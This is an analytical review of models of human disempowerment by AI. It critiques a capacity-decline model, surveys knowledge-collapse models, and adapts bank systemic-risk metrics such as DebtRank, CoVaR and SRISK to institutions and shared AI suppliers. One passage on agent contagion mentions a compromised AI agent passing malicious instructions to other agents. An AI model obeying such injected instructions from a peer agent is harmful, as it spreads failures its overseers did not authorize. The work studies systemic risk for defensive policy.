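Capacity is an institution's human ability to contest and change AI recommendations. Delegation is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, and salience is how much AI amplifies urgent news. The function *f* rises with salience and falls with capacity. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09 and reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Lower values (0.03 and 0.02) lengthen this to 40 to 50 years, and higher values (0.15 for both) shorten it to 8 to 12 years.

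The first equation has no term for learning, hiring or training, so capacity can stay level or fall but can never rise. Decline is therefore an assumption of the model, not a result. Sahoo nevertheless describes two stable outcomes, one for institutions that start with high capacity and one for those that start with low capacity. A system returns to a stable state after a small disturbance, but an institution in this model that loses a few experts never replaces them, so the only stable state is zero capacity. If *f* gave no delegation at high capacity, an institution could remain where it was, but it still couldn't recover from a setback.

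The dates can't be recalculated exactly because the paper specifies neither *f* nor the capacity level at which recovery becomes impossible. However, if we assume that institutions delegate everything from the first year, that the disuse term never applies, and that the point of no return is a quarter of the original capacity, the three scenarios take 17, 46 and 9 years, all within the reported ranges. If the disuse term applies every year instead, no single threshold fits both the slow and the middle scenario. The dates may therefore be little more than the time it takes something shrinking by 8%, 3% or 15% a year to fall to a quarter of its original size. Anything that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage eventually passes any threshold above zero, which weakens Sahoo's argument that reaching a threshold in all three scenarios is a sign of robustness. The paper's simulated remedies depend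 on the same equation.

The evidence for the two rates is also weak. For *α*, Sahoo cites studies in which organizations lose 5% to 10% of a capability a year and others in which people lose 10% to 20% of a cognitive skill a month. The monthly figures compound to more than 70% a year, so almost any value of *α* would fall within the range of the cited studies.

The main difficulty in using the model to study the spread of disempowerment is its single capacity variable. Sahoo's text describes economic, political and cultural losses that amplify one another, but the equations have no separate domains and so no couplings between them. They could represent one ministry, but they can't show whether a loss there would spread to a newspaper.

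Sahoo tests the model against the US federal budget. Spending on prevention, such as preparedness and long-term planning, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in 2020 dollars. The paper also gives this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, but that would put the total for 2007 at about $174 billion, when the government actually spent trillions. The percentages must refer to a much smaller total, perhaps the programs that Sahoo classified as prevention or crisis response. Even with correct shares, the test would show whether crises draw money away from prevention, not whether officials had lost the ability to overrule AI, which allocated hardly any of the budget in those years.

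Sahoo acknowledges that the study covers a single country, that the parameters are uncertain and that the model treats salience as an external input. Adding a learning term would fix a more basic problem.

### Models in which people can relearn

Several recent models of individual skill include learning, and they show when two stable states can arise. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) let skill grow with practice and fade with delegation. If people always delegate the same share of their tasks, skill settles at one level, wherever it starts. When people delegate half their tasks and skill fades twice as readily as it grows, that level is a third of the maximum. Two stable states appear only if people also delegate more whenever AI does better than they do. They then end up either fully skilled and working alone, or unskilled and delegating everything.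 If the AI is at half the maximum skill, a person with the same skill who delegates a third of their tasks is on the boundary between these two outcomes.

So a tipping point requires a way for skill to grow and a loop in which skill loss and delegation increase each other. The loop must also be stronger than whatever opposes it. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), one opposing force is that AI-assisted work becomes less original, and so less valuable, as more people use AI. If this effect is strong enough, there is only one stable state. In the paper's main example it is weaker, and the population switches abruptly to AI once AI's basic benefit reaches 0.925 of the value of a fully skilled person's own work. Because their own skills have declined by then, people do not switch back until the benefit falls to 0.325, a dependence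 on history called hysteresis.

In the same model, people who rarely switch between working alone and using AI split into a highly skilled group and a dependent group. The split weakens the collective lock-in because the skilled group still does well without AI. An average skill level would hide this split, just as an average of leverage hides who holds it.

Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue in *The enrichment paradox* that losing nearly all capability is almost irreversible. People could hardly recover even if AI disappeared, since learning requires existing capability. Their equation allows a small amount of learning from nothing, and they estimate the recovery time as 100 divided by the normal learning rate. That estimate would hold if learning stayed at its initial pace, but in their equation it speeds up as capability returns. If people stop delegating entirely, capability rises from zero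 to one half in about 4.6 divided by the learning rate, which is about twice as long as it takes to rise from one tenth to one half. The loss persists in this model mainly because people go on delegating. For an institution, that would make the decision to take work back from AI more important than the remaining skill of its staff.

Park and colleagues also fit their capability equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, and it explains 95% of the variation with three parameters. In this fit, internet use stands in for delegation and is an input the model doesn't predict. The fit therefore doesn't test whether falling capability leads people to delegate more, the effect that produces the tipping point.

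### A tipping point derived from people's choices

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, go further by deriving both learning and its decline from what people gain by making an effort. Their model divides knowledge into two kinds. General knowledge is shared, like an understanding of how a disease works, while specific knowledge is about one case, like a particular patient's symptoms. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. People who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, but they ignore this contribution when deciding how hard to work because they gain nothing personally from it.

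AI supplies advice about specific cases, so people rationally make less effort and contribute less to the general knowledge that everyone needs. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Each generation inherits the previous one's stock of general knowledge, and a smaller stock makes effort less rewarding.

Whether this spiral has a tipping point depends on what happens when the stock of general knowledge, *X*, is close to zero:

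1. Obsolescence removes an amount proportional to *X*² in each period, so people must replace that much to keep the stock level.
2. The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of *X*.
3. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by *ε*%, effort is proportional to *X*^(*ε*/2).
4. As *X* approaches zero, effort falls faster than the amount needed if *ε*/2 is greater than 2, that is, if *ε* is greater than 4.

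If *ε* is below 4, AI reduces general knowledge but can't destroy it, and any remaining stock grows back to a positive level. If *ε* is above 4, a stock below a critical level shrinks to nothing, while a larger one can sustain itself as long as AI advice is not too accurate. This critical level rises as AI improves, and beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge collapses whatever its starting level. Unlike in Sahoo's model, both the tipping point and the condition for it follow from the equations.

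The derivation also shows when a collapse is reversible. Acemoglu and colleagues find that less accurate AI lowers the critical stock. According to the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, the best policy would generally start with a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to rebuild knowledge, and then cap their accuracy. But if *ε* is above 4, a critical stock exists even without AI, and a moratorium that begins after knowledge has fallen below that level will fail, however long it lasts.

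There may be little room for error. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the accuracy that makes people best off in the long run with the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. For very large communities, the ratio of the first to the second approaches *ε*/(1 + *ε*). They conclude that a planner would stay a fixed fraction away from the tipping point. But when *ε* is above 4, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the way to collapse, so a planner who overestimated the tipping point by a quarter would pass it.

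The result depends on assumptions that critics have questioned. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to the assumption that every generation consists of identical people who never overlap with the next, and argues that adding older people would change the stability results. The equations partly support this. If some people taught or studied regardless of the reward, even a little of this effort would keep the stock from reaching zero, though it could still get stuck at a low level. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accepts the mechanism but stresses that catastrophe is not guaranteed. Kallel cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The decline is evidence that people contribute less when AI can help them, but it doesn't show that *ε* is above 4 or that programming knowledge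 is near a critical level.

The main version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI contribute, the collapsed state retains some knowledge. This is reassuring about decision quality but not about leverage. If AI did all the research, general knowledge could be plentiful while nobody needed people to produce it, and a model of leverage would have to count that as a loss.

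Oversight of a government, like general knowledge, is a shared benefit that individuals have little personal reason to add to. A citizen who attends council meetings or reads the accounts helps everyone a little but gains almost nothing personally, and the effort is more worthwhile if courts and newspapers are ready to act on the findings. A modeler could therefore replace the stock of knowledge with a stock of public oversight and repeat the four steps. The critical value of 4 would not carry over, because it comes from the square root in the second step. If the reward for effort were proportional to the stock itself, the critical value would be 2. To find out which value is closer, researchers would have to measure how much less time people spend on oversight when the institutions that act on it weaken.

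## Scoring institutions with systemic-risk metrics from finance

A government that wanted to protect human leverage could not give every institution equal attention, so it would need to know where a loss would spread furthest. Bank regulators face a similar problem. *Identifying Systemically Important Companies by Using the Credit Network* explains that Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2007–2008 financial crisis, recommends that banks hold extra capital if their failure would endanger the financial system. Capital, or equity, is a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses.

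Economists have proposed dozens of systemic-risk metrics to identify systemically important banks. These metrics measure how much damage one institution's failure would do to the whole system, or how exposed the institution is to the system's failure. All of them rely on data about debts, purchases or share prices, so anyone modeling leverage would need a substitute for those data.

### Clearing payments

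If banks owe one another money, what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to solve for all the payments at once. *Clearing Payment Vector*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists the three rules they used: a bank cannot pay out more than it has, its shareholders get nothing until it has paid its debts, and a bank in default pays its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Each bank therefore pays the smaller of two amounts:

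payment = min(total debts, outside cash + payments from other banks)

Suppose banks A and B each owe $10 million to the other and $10 million to depositors, and each has $10 million in outside cash. Both banks can pay in full. If A then loses $6 million, it can pay only $14 million of its $20 million debt, even if B pays in full. Half of that goes to B, which can now pay only $17 million, and this reduces what A can pay. If a and b are the banks' total payments in millions of dollars, they settle where a = 4 + b/2 and b = 10 + a/2, so A pays $12 million and B pays $16 million. B would have paid in full if A had, so the calculation separates the original failure from the one it caused.

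A's depositors lose $4 million and B's lose $2 million. The total equals A's original loss, because the debts between the banks redistributed the loss without adding to it. No accounting rule keeps the total fixed in this way when people lose influence over institutions. A lender also can't lose more than it lent, whereas people in a town whose newspaper closes may lose influence over the council, the school board and the police at once.

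Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. The conditions exclude cases such as two banks that owe each other $10 million and have no outside cash, where the banks could consistently both pay in full or both pay nothing. A later paper with the same title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), assumes that payments are zero if there is no outside cash, since nobody could make the first one. Leverage can have the same ambiguity. If voters influence the legislature only because courts enforce election law, and the courts are independent only because the legislature leaves them alone, then voters' influence and the courts' independence could both last or both fail. A modeler would have to find out what outside this loop supports either one, such as people's ability to strike.

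Calculating clearing payments could still be useful where institutions make countable promises to each other. Two tax offices, for example, might each promise to lend the other twenty staff who can work without AI. If both needed help in the same month, the calculation would show how many of those staff would arrive. It would use staff lists and written agreements, which are easy to collect, but it would measure the ability to recover from a loss of control rather than how the loss spreads.

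### DebtRank and its update rule

In the clearing calculation, a bank harms its creditors only once it fails. *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) lets losses spread earlier. As *Reconstruction methods for networks* (2018) explains, a loan to a weakened borrower is worth less even while the borrower still pays, because default has become more likely. This makes DebtRank better suited to modeling human leverage, which people can lose gradually.

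The strength of each link, *W*, is the size of a loan divided by the lender's capital, up to a maximum of 1. If a bank with $10 million of capital has lent $2 million to another bank, *W* is 0.2, and the lender loses a tenth of its capital when the borrower loses half of its own. With *h* for the share of capital that a bank has lost, the rule for bank *i* is

*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = min[1, *h*ᵢ(*t*) + Σ *W*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ(*t*)]

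where the sum includes only those banks *j* that suffered their first loss in round *t*. A bank passes on its distress once, in the next round, and then becomes inactive. It can lose more capital after that but passes nothing further on. DebtRank is the final loss of all the banks, weighted by each bank's share of the network's economic value, minus the loss that started the process.

Battiston and colleagues let each bank pass on distress only once because a loss that kept circling a loop would count the same damage repeatedly, and the total could exceed everything there was to lose. A follow-up by Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, found a way to avoid the double counting without stopping the circulation. Banks continue to pass on losses until they fail, but in each round they pass on only what they have lost since the previous one:

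*h*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = min[1, *h*ᵢ(*t*) + Σ *Λ*ᵢⱼ(*h*ⱼ(*t*) − *h*ⱼ(*t* − 1))]

Here *Λ* is the same ratio as *W* but without the maximum. If no bank fails, the final losses are (*I* − *Λ*)^(−1) *h*(1), where *h*(1) lists the initial losses. This is the steady-state formula from the coupled equations, with the same condition that the largest eigenvalue must be below 1. But in the coupled equations AI keeps applying pressure and people keep recovering, whereas in DebtRank one initial loss spreads without any recovery.

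The original rule gives a lower bound on the losses under the later one, but it was still the more widely used of the two when *What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) compared them.

### Scoring the economy, the state and culture

The invented coupling matrix for the three domains can replace *W*. Suppose people lose 0.1 of their leverage in the economy. In the first round, they lose 0.05 in the state and 0.03 in culture as a result. Those two domains then pass on their losses once, adding losses of 0.018 in the economy, 0.009 in the state and 0.010 in culture. The total loss is 0.217, compared with 0.267 if losses recirculate fully. Subtracting the initial 0.1 and giving each domain a weight of one third produces a DebtRank of 0.039.

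The two totals differ by 0.050, which is the loss that would have continued around the loops. The original rule therefore captures about 70% of the spread in this example. It also ranks the domains in the same order as the full calculation. The first two columns of figures show this by giving the total spread, excluding the initial loss, when each domain in turn loses 0.1.

| Domain that loses 0.1 | Spread, one pass | Spread, full recirculation | Spread, one pass, if the economy does not affect the state |
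|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| State | 0.082 | 0.119 | 0.067 |
| Culture | 0.063 | 0.092 | 0.058 |

The gap grows as the couplings approach the point at which losses run away. With all six couplings 50% stronger, a loss of 0.1 in the economy leads to a total loss of 0.303 under the original rule and 0.744 with recirculation. With the couplings twice as strong, the original rule gives only 0.408, while the recirculating version keeps adding losses until people have no leverage left in at least one domain. The recirculating version is therefore the better choice for a modeler who wants a warning of runaway losses.

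Errors in the couplings affect the ranking much more than the choice of rule does. In the last column, the coupling from the economy to the state is set to zero instead of 0.5, and the economy drops from first place to last. Research on oil states was supposed to determine this coupling, but the range it supports includes zero. The weights can also change the order. If the state counts for 60% of the total and the other domains for 20% each, culture overtakes the state under both rules, because most of the damage from a loss in culture falls on the state. Economic value provides the weights for banks, but for leverage somebody has to decide how much influence over the government matters compared with influence over wages.

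Neither version can make two simultaneous losses worse than the sum of their separate effects. If people lose 0.1 in both the economy and the state, the original rule gives a spread of 0.150, less than the 0.199 from adding the two separate scores, because neither domain passes on what it receives from the other. *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026) reports the same pattern when two institutions in a financial network fail together. With recirculation, the combined spread equals the sum until some loss reaches its maximum. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that losing several kinds of power at once is worse, because each used to compensate for the others. The original rule can't represent compensation because *h* must stay between 0 and 1, which rules out gains. The later formula allows negative couplings, but it keeps them fixed even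 when people have little leverage left to compensate with.

### DebtRank's record with banks

Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to the 22 largest borrowers from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programs, which at their peak had $1.2 trillion in loans outstanding. The average score rose from 0.08 at the start of the financial crisis to 0.52 at its height. By then many institutions could each affect more than 70% of the network's value, although each held less than 10% of its assets. The correlation between size and score was always below 0.4. DebtRank responded earlier than the three other network measures it was compared with.

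These results are less reliable than they sound, and Battiston and colleagues themselves advise caution because the network is a proxy. Data on loans between the banks was confidential, so the researchers used the banks' shareholdings in one another at the end of 2007 instead, and based the maximum strength of a link on figures for Brazilian banks. They also strengthened the links as the banks' market values fell, so part of the rise in the scores reflects falling share prices, which investors could see without a network model.

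Bardoscia and colleagues had better data for 183 listed European banks from 2008 to 2013, but knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing. So they generated 100 plausible networks that matched those totals, then reduced the value of every bank's outside assets by 0.5%. Losses were 1.3 to 1.7 times as large as under the original rule. The banks that would do the most damage were also the most vulnerable.

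The same reconstruction would not work for leverage. Nobody records how much leverage a newspaper provides to all other institutions combined, so a reconstructed network would have no totals to match.

### Inferring risk from share prices

Two popular metrics avoid the problem of hidden links by using market prices. CoVaR starts from value at risk, the loss that an institution exceeds only rarely, for example in one week out of a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, calculate the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in distress, then subtract its value when the bank is having a median week. The difference, ΔCoVaR, is the bank's score. They estimate it with a quantile regression, which fits a line to the system's worst outcomes instead of its average ones:

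ΔCoVaR = *β* × (the bank's value at risk − its median loss)

Suppose a bank's shares lose nothing in a median week and 12% in a one-in-a-hundred week, and *β* is 0.25. The bank's distress is then associated with a 3-percentage-point increase in the system's value at risk.

Adrian and Brunnermeier stress that ΔCoVaR is not a causal measure. If fifty small lenders hold the same kind of mortgage, they will all do badly in the same weeks, and each will get a high score even if its own failure would hurt nobody. They consider this desirable because the lenders are dangerous as a group. It is a defect in a model of spread, because the score does not distinguish contagion from common exposure. They also advise regulators not to use ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or to set taxes with it.

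The calculation can also run in either direction, measuring an institution's exposure to a crisis in the system or the danger it poses to the system. A venture capital firm would probably rank higher on exposure, because it is likely to suffer in a financial crisis but its own bad weeks are weak evidence of wider trouble.

SRISK concerns exposure. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define it as the capital a firm would be expected to lack after the stock market fell by more than 10% in a month:

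SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*)*W*(1 − *L*)

*D* is the firm's debt, *W* the market value of its shares (not the link strength in DebtRank), *L* the fraction of that value it is expected to lose in the crisis, and *k* the capital it needs as a share of its assets, set at 8%. A bank with $95 billion of debt and shares worth $10 billion might be expected to lose 40% of its share value. It would then have $6 billion of equity and $101 billion of assets, for which it would need $8.08 billion of capital, so its SRISK is $2.08 billion.

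Share prices can't replace data on people's leverage, and may even move in the wrong direction, because a company's shares can rise when it replaces its staff and they lose their bargaining power. Yearly democracy scores measure something relevant but are too infrequent. Adrian and Brunnermeier had an average of 736 weekly observations for each institution. In fifty years of annual scores, the expected number of 1-in-100 bad years is only 0.5.

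SRISK's arithmetic is easier to reuse than its data. For example, a bank regulator might have 50 examiners who can check a model without help from another model, and need at least 40. If it would lose 30% of them in a year when AI companies were hiring heavily, it would have 35 left, five too few. The inputs would come from personnel records and past resignations. This calculation would identify institutions close to losing their ability to oversee others, but it would not estimate how far the loss would then spread.

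### Whether the rankings can be trusted

Market-based metrics have had some success with banks. SRISK ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to systemic risk in the first quarter of 2005, more than two years before the crisis. It also helped to predict which firms would receive capital from the Federal Reserve, even after Brownlees and Engle controlled for size. A rescue shows that a firm was in trouble, but it doesn't show that its failure would have harmed others. Adrian and Brunnermeier report that a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR, calculated at the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen during the crisis, but this test compares the metric with its own later values.

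Different systemic-risk metrics rank firms differently. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures* (Benoit, Colletaz and colleagues, 2013) compared three metrics for large US financial firms from 2000 to 2010: ΔCoVaR, SRISK and marginal expected shortfall, which is the average loss on a firm's shares when the market falls sharply. On most days, no firm was in the top ten of all three. Regulators could also have learned most of what the rankings showed from simpler figures. Ranking firms by marginal expected shortfall gave much the same order as ranking them by their ordinary sensitivity to the market, and ranking them by SRISK gave much the same order as ranking them by their debts. A single factor explained between 83% and 100% of the variation in the scores. Benoit and colleagues did not try to choose the best metric, because nobody can observe, even afterwards,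 how much one firm contributed to the risk of the whole system.

According to Federal Reserve staff (2020), SRISK is also biased because it treats surplus capital as a negative shortfall. If a bank is equally likely to end a crisis $4 billion short or with $4 billion to spare, the two outcomes cancel and its SRISK is zero, although its expected shortfall is $2 billion. The staff proposed a corrected version.

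Even a perfectly designed metric would suffer from estimation error. *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2015) assumes that marginal expected shortfall and CoVaR measure exactly the right thing, and estimates what share of the riskiest tenth of firms a regulator could identify beyond reasonable doubt. Using daily share returns for the 200 largest US financial firms over five-year periods, the regulator could identify 39% of them with marginal expected shortfall and 6% with CoVaR.

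They then worked out how reliable a metric has to be before a regulator should target individual banks. Making every bank hold more capital costs *κ* a year and prevents crises. Applying the rule only to banks that the metric identifies as risky costs (1 − *φ*)*χ* + *φψκ* a year, where *φ* is the share of risky banks that the metric identifies, *χ* is the expected yearly cost of crises and *ψ* is the share of banks that are risky. The first term covers crises caused by the risky banks that the metric misses. With their figures of 2.64% of national output for *χ*, 0.72% for *κ* and 10% for *ψ*, targeting costs less only if *φ* is at least 75%. At 39%, targeting costs about 1.64% of output a year, more than twice as much as the rule for every bank.

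More data from quiet years might not solve the problem. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found in *Model risk of risk models* that different risk models give similar readings in calm periods but diverge when markets are in distress, which is when regulators most need them.

### The few firms that carry most of the risk

Supply chains offer a closer parallel to institutions than share prices do, because firms depend on one another for particular things. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses Hungarian value-added tax records to reconstruct the purchases among 91,595 firms. Its economic systemic risk index is the fraction of the network's output that would be affected if one firm stopped operating and nobody replaced its supplies or orders.

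The index distinguishes essential inputs from useful ones. A tire maker can't produce anything without rubber, but it can manage for a while without consultants. If an essential input falls by half, output falls by at least half, however plentiful the other inputs are. Losing a useful input only partly reduces output. Strict and tolerant dependency differ in the same way. A tenants' association may need a court to enforce the law and merely benefit from a newspaper that reports on landlords. One could write the tenants' leverage as min(court, 0.8 + 0.2 × newspaper), with each support on a scale from 0 to 1. The tenants keep 80% of their leverage if the newspaper closes, but only 50% if the court becomes half as effective, even if the newspaper is unaffected.

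In 2017, only 32 Hungarian firms had very high systemic-risk scores, each affecting about 23% of output, and only 165 firms affected more than 1%. Diem and colleagues report that the top 32 account for 45% of all systemic risk and the top 100 for 74%. These shares come from adding up the firms' scores, which counts much of the same damage 32 times, because about two thirds of the top 32 depend on one another so heavily that if any of them fails, the rest fail too. The remaining third are mostly small firms that supply the others with something essential. Size predicts the score well for ordinary firms but not for the highest-scoring ones, the largest of which is thousands of times bigger than the smallest.

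The result depends on which inputs count as essential. Diem and colleagues found that 66 firms each affected about 42% of output if every input was treated as essential, but that the group of extremely risky firms disappeared if none was. They had no direct data on which inputs were essential, so they classified them by industry, assuming for example that manufacturers need physical goods but can do without services. The index also leaves out foreign trade, which is a serious gap for a country as open as Hungary. It treats the network as fixed, but the network changed enough that only 20 of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016 were still in that group a year later.

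Industry totals can't replace firm-level detail. Diem and colleagues compared two shocks that each removed 18% of activity in electronic components. One closed a single firm, and the other cut a different firm's activity by 59%. The shocks affected other industries very differently because the two firms had few suppliers or customers in common. The three-domain model may miss such differences because it also averages over each domain.

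### Which metrics are worth adapting

CoVaR is the easiest metric to rule out. It is estimated from market prices, and leverage has nothing resembling a price. Even if it had one, CoVaR could not distinguish spread between institutions from common exposure. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2015) divides research on systemic risk into detailed studies of single channels, which need confidential data, and broad measures based on market prices, which no particular theory supports. Without a price, a modeler of leverage can use only the first approach.

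For a model with a few domains, the recirculating version of DebtRank is the best choice. It takes almost no extra work once a modeler has the coupling matrix, but it adds little information, since it repeats the steady-state calculation for each starting point. The modeler should run it across the whole plausible range of each coupling and report how often each domain ranks first. A ranking from one set of values would mean very little, because a single uncertain coupling was enough to reverse the economy's position in the example above.

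The supply-chain index could do more, because it can rank individual institutions and requires judgments that people who work in them can make. They would say which other institutions their public's influence relies on, and whether that influence would survive the loss of each one, without having to estimate a precise coupling strength. Diem and colleagues suggest similar surveys to find out which inputs firms really need. A model of 300 institutions has 89,700 possible links, but if each institution named its ten most important supports, a survey would need only 3,000 answers. The survey would have to include the public as well as officials, because officials may overestimate how much anyone can influence them. The list of Hungary's riskiest firms changes over time, which suggests repeating the survey every year.

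More readily available data could help map the links between institutions. Exact supply-network data exist for very few countries, so *Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) tested whether phone records could replace tax data, and identified the high-risk companies. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) starts from industry totals instead. Records of meetings and contracts between institutions could similarly show which institutions to ask about.

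Scores based on a survey of 300 institutions would probably be no more reliable than scores based on decades of daily share prices. The survey scores could help a government decide which institutions to examine first, but they would be a poor reason to protect only a few. The reasoning of Danielsson and colleagues implies that a safeguard that costs little compared with the loss it prevents should apply to every institution, unless the scores can identify most of the dangerous ones. One such safeguard is keeping some staff who can do the work without AI.

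## Separating spread from shared dependence on AI suppliers

Institutions can lose human leverage at the same time without affecting one another. If forty town councils buy the same AI system to draft their budgets, and the system never proposes a higher property tax, councillors in all forty towns may stop considering one. This is common exposure, in which a single cause affects several institutions directly. A firebreak between the towns would stop losses from spreading, but it would do nothing about the shared system. A modeler therefore has to work out how much of a loss comes from spread and how much from common exposure.

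### Why correlation cannot tell them apart

Suppose AI puts a pressure of 0.1 on all three domains in the earlier example instead of on the economy alone. With the same invented couplings, people lose 0.201 of their leverage in the economy, 0.264 in the state and 0.213 in culture, a total of 0.678. The direct pressure accounts for 0.3 of this total, which would remain if a government cut every coupling, and spread accounts for the other 0.378.

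Someone who observes only the three losses can't recover this division. The steady state gives one equation per domain, but there are nine unknowns (three pressures and six couplings). Very different explanations therefore produce the same losses, apart from rounding:

| Explanation | Pressure on economy, state, culture | Couplings | Total loss without couplings | Total loss without AI pressure on state and culture |
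|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause and spread | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | As before | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| Shared cause only | 0.201, 0.264, 0.213 | None | 0.678 | 0.201 |
| Spread from the economy | 0.1, 0, 0 | Economy to state 1.0, economy to culture 0.8, others as before | 0.100 | 0.678 |

Cutting the couplings won't help if the second explanation is right, nor will removing AI from ministries and newsrooms if the third is. Correlation doesn't distinguish between them, because doubling the pressures would double all three losses in every row.

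### What institutions can share

Two institutions can have the same exposure without using the same product. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish four levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

1. Single-model risk arises when many institutions rely on one model. If it is biased, it distorts hiring, lending and content moderation together.
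2. Multi-model risk arises when different models fail in the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar data. Traders who use them might then all sell at once.
3. Model-platform risk arises when AI on a large platform creates feedback loops or spreads harmful behavior, as when recommendation algorithms that maximize engagement produce echo chambers.
4. Model-institution risk arises when AI becomes part of government, policing or finance. A predictive policing system can build old biases into decisions about where to send officers.

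The first two levels are forms of common exposure. The other two describe how deeply AI is embedded, and either can occur with or without spread. A biased policing system may harm one city for years without affecting the courts or the next city's police.

Hacker and his co-authors criticize the EU's AI Act for basing its presumption of systemic risk mainly on the computing power used to train a model. By that standard, a small model used in every tax office in a country could escape attention. Common exposure depends more on how many institutions use a model, and what they use it for, than on the model's size.

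### A risk that more agents do not dilute

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate what a shared model does to the risk of a large group of AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions. Both authors work in the US Federal Reserve System. In their model, each agent causes some harm through its own independent mistakes, with an average of *μ*. With probability *p*, a fault in the shared model also adds harm of size *M* to every agent. As the number of agents grows, the average harm per agent in the worst cases approaches

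*Mp*/(1 − *τ*) + *μ*

where *τ* sets which cases count as the worst. If it is 0.95, they are the worst 5%. The formula holds if the shared fault is rarer than that.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, *M* is 1, *p* is 3% and *μ* is 0.15. The worst 5% of cases include all of the 3% in which the shared fault occurs, so the fault adds three fifths of *M*, or 0.6, to the average over those cases, bringing it to 0.75. The average over all cases is only 0.18. The worst-case figure stays at 0.75 however many agents there are, whereas without a shared fault it would fall towards 0.15 as the number of agents grew, because independent mistakes average out.

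Going from forty councils to four hundred would therefore not reduce their shared risk. If only half of them used the shared model, the floor would fall to 0.45, as long as the other half's models did not fail at the same time.

### When agents react to one another

Nagaraj and Lee's second result concerns spread. In a self-exciting process, each incident makes further incidents more likely, as when one compromised agent passes malicious instructions to others. Let *b* list how often each agent would have incidents by itself, and let *Γ* contain the average number of further incidents that one incident directly causes at each agent. The long-run rates are then

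*r* = (*I* − *Γ*)^(−1) *b*

This has the same form as the steady state of the coupled equations, and again the largest eigenvalue must be below 1. If all agents are alike and each incident causes *η* others on average, each agent's rate is *b*/(1 − *η*). An agent that would have two incidents a year by itself has four if *η* is 0.5 and twenty if it is 0.9. If *η* is 1 or more, there is no stable rate. But an agent could also have twenty incidents a year by itself, without contagion, so we can't tell from the total how close the system is to the critical value.

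A third possibility is that agents copy one another. Nagaraj and Lee show that this can create a shared risk, even if every agent runs a different model, when agents defer to their peers more under stress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3% of cases are stressful, and that each agent adds 20% of its peers' average harm to its own in normal cases and 70% in stressful ones. With *μ* at 0.15, the average harm is 0.15/0.8, or about 0.19, in normal cases and 0.15/0.3, or 0.5, in stressful ones. In the worst 5% of cases it averages 0.375, nearly twice the overall average, although the agents share only the stressful conditions.

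Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress. Nagaraj and Lee cite a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human finance professionals. This suggests that AI agents copy little in ordinary conditions, though agents told to maximize profit copied more when copying was profitable.

All the parameters in the paper are illustrative, and *p* would be especially hard to estimate because there may be no past shared faults to count. Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that aggregate data can't distinguish between a hidden common cause, contagion and copying. Economists call a version of this the reflection problem, because watching a person and their mirror image move together doesn't reveal which one causes the other to move. More data of the same kind would not solve it. Researchers would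 have to change who can influence whom, or find a case where an outside event did so.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The floor would matter less if institutions with different suppliers had independent faults. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, which suggests that different suppliers' models become more alike as they improve.

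Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case human recruiters would have rejected them too.

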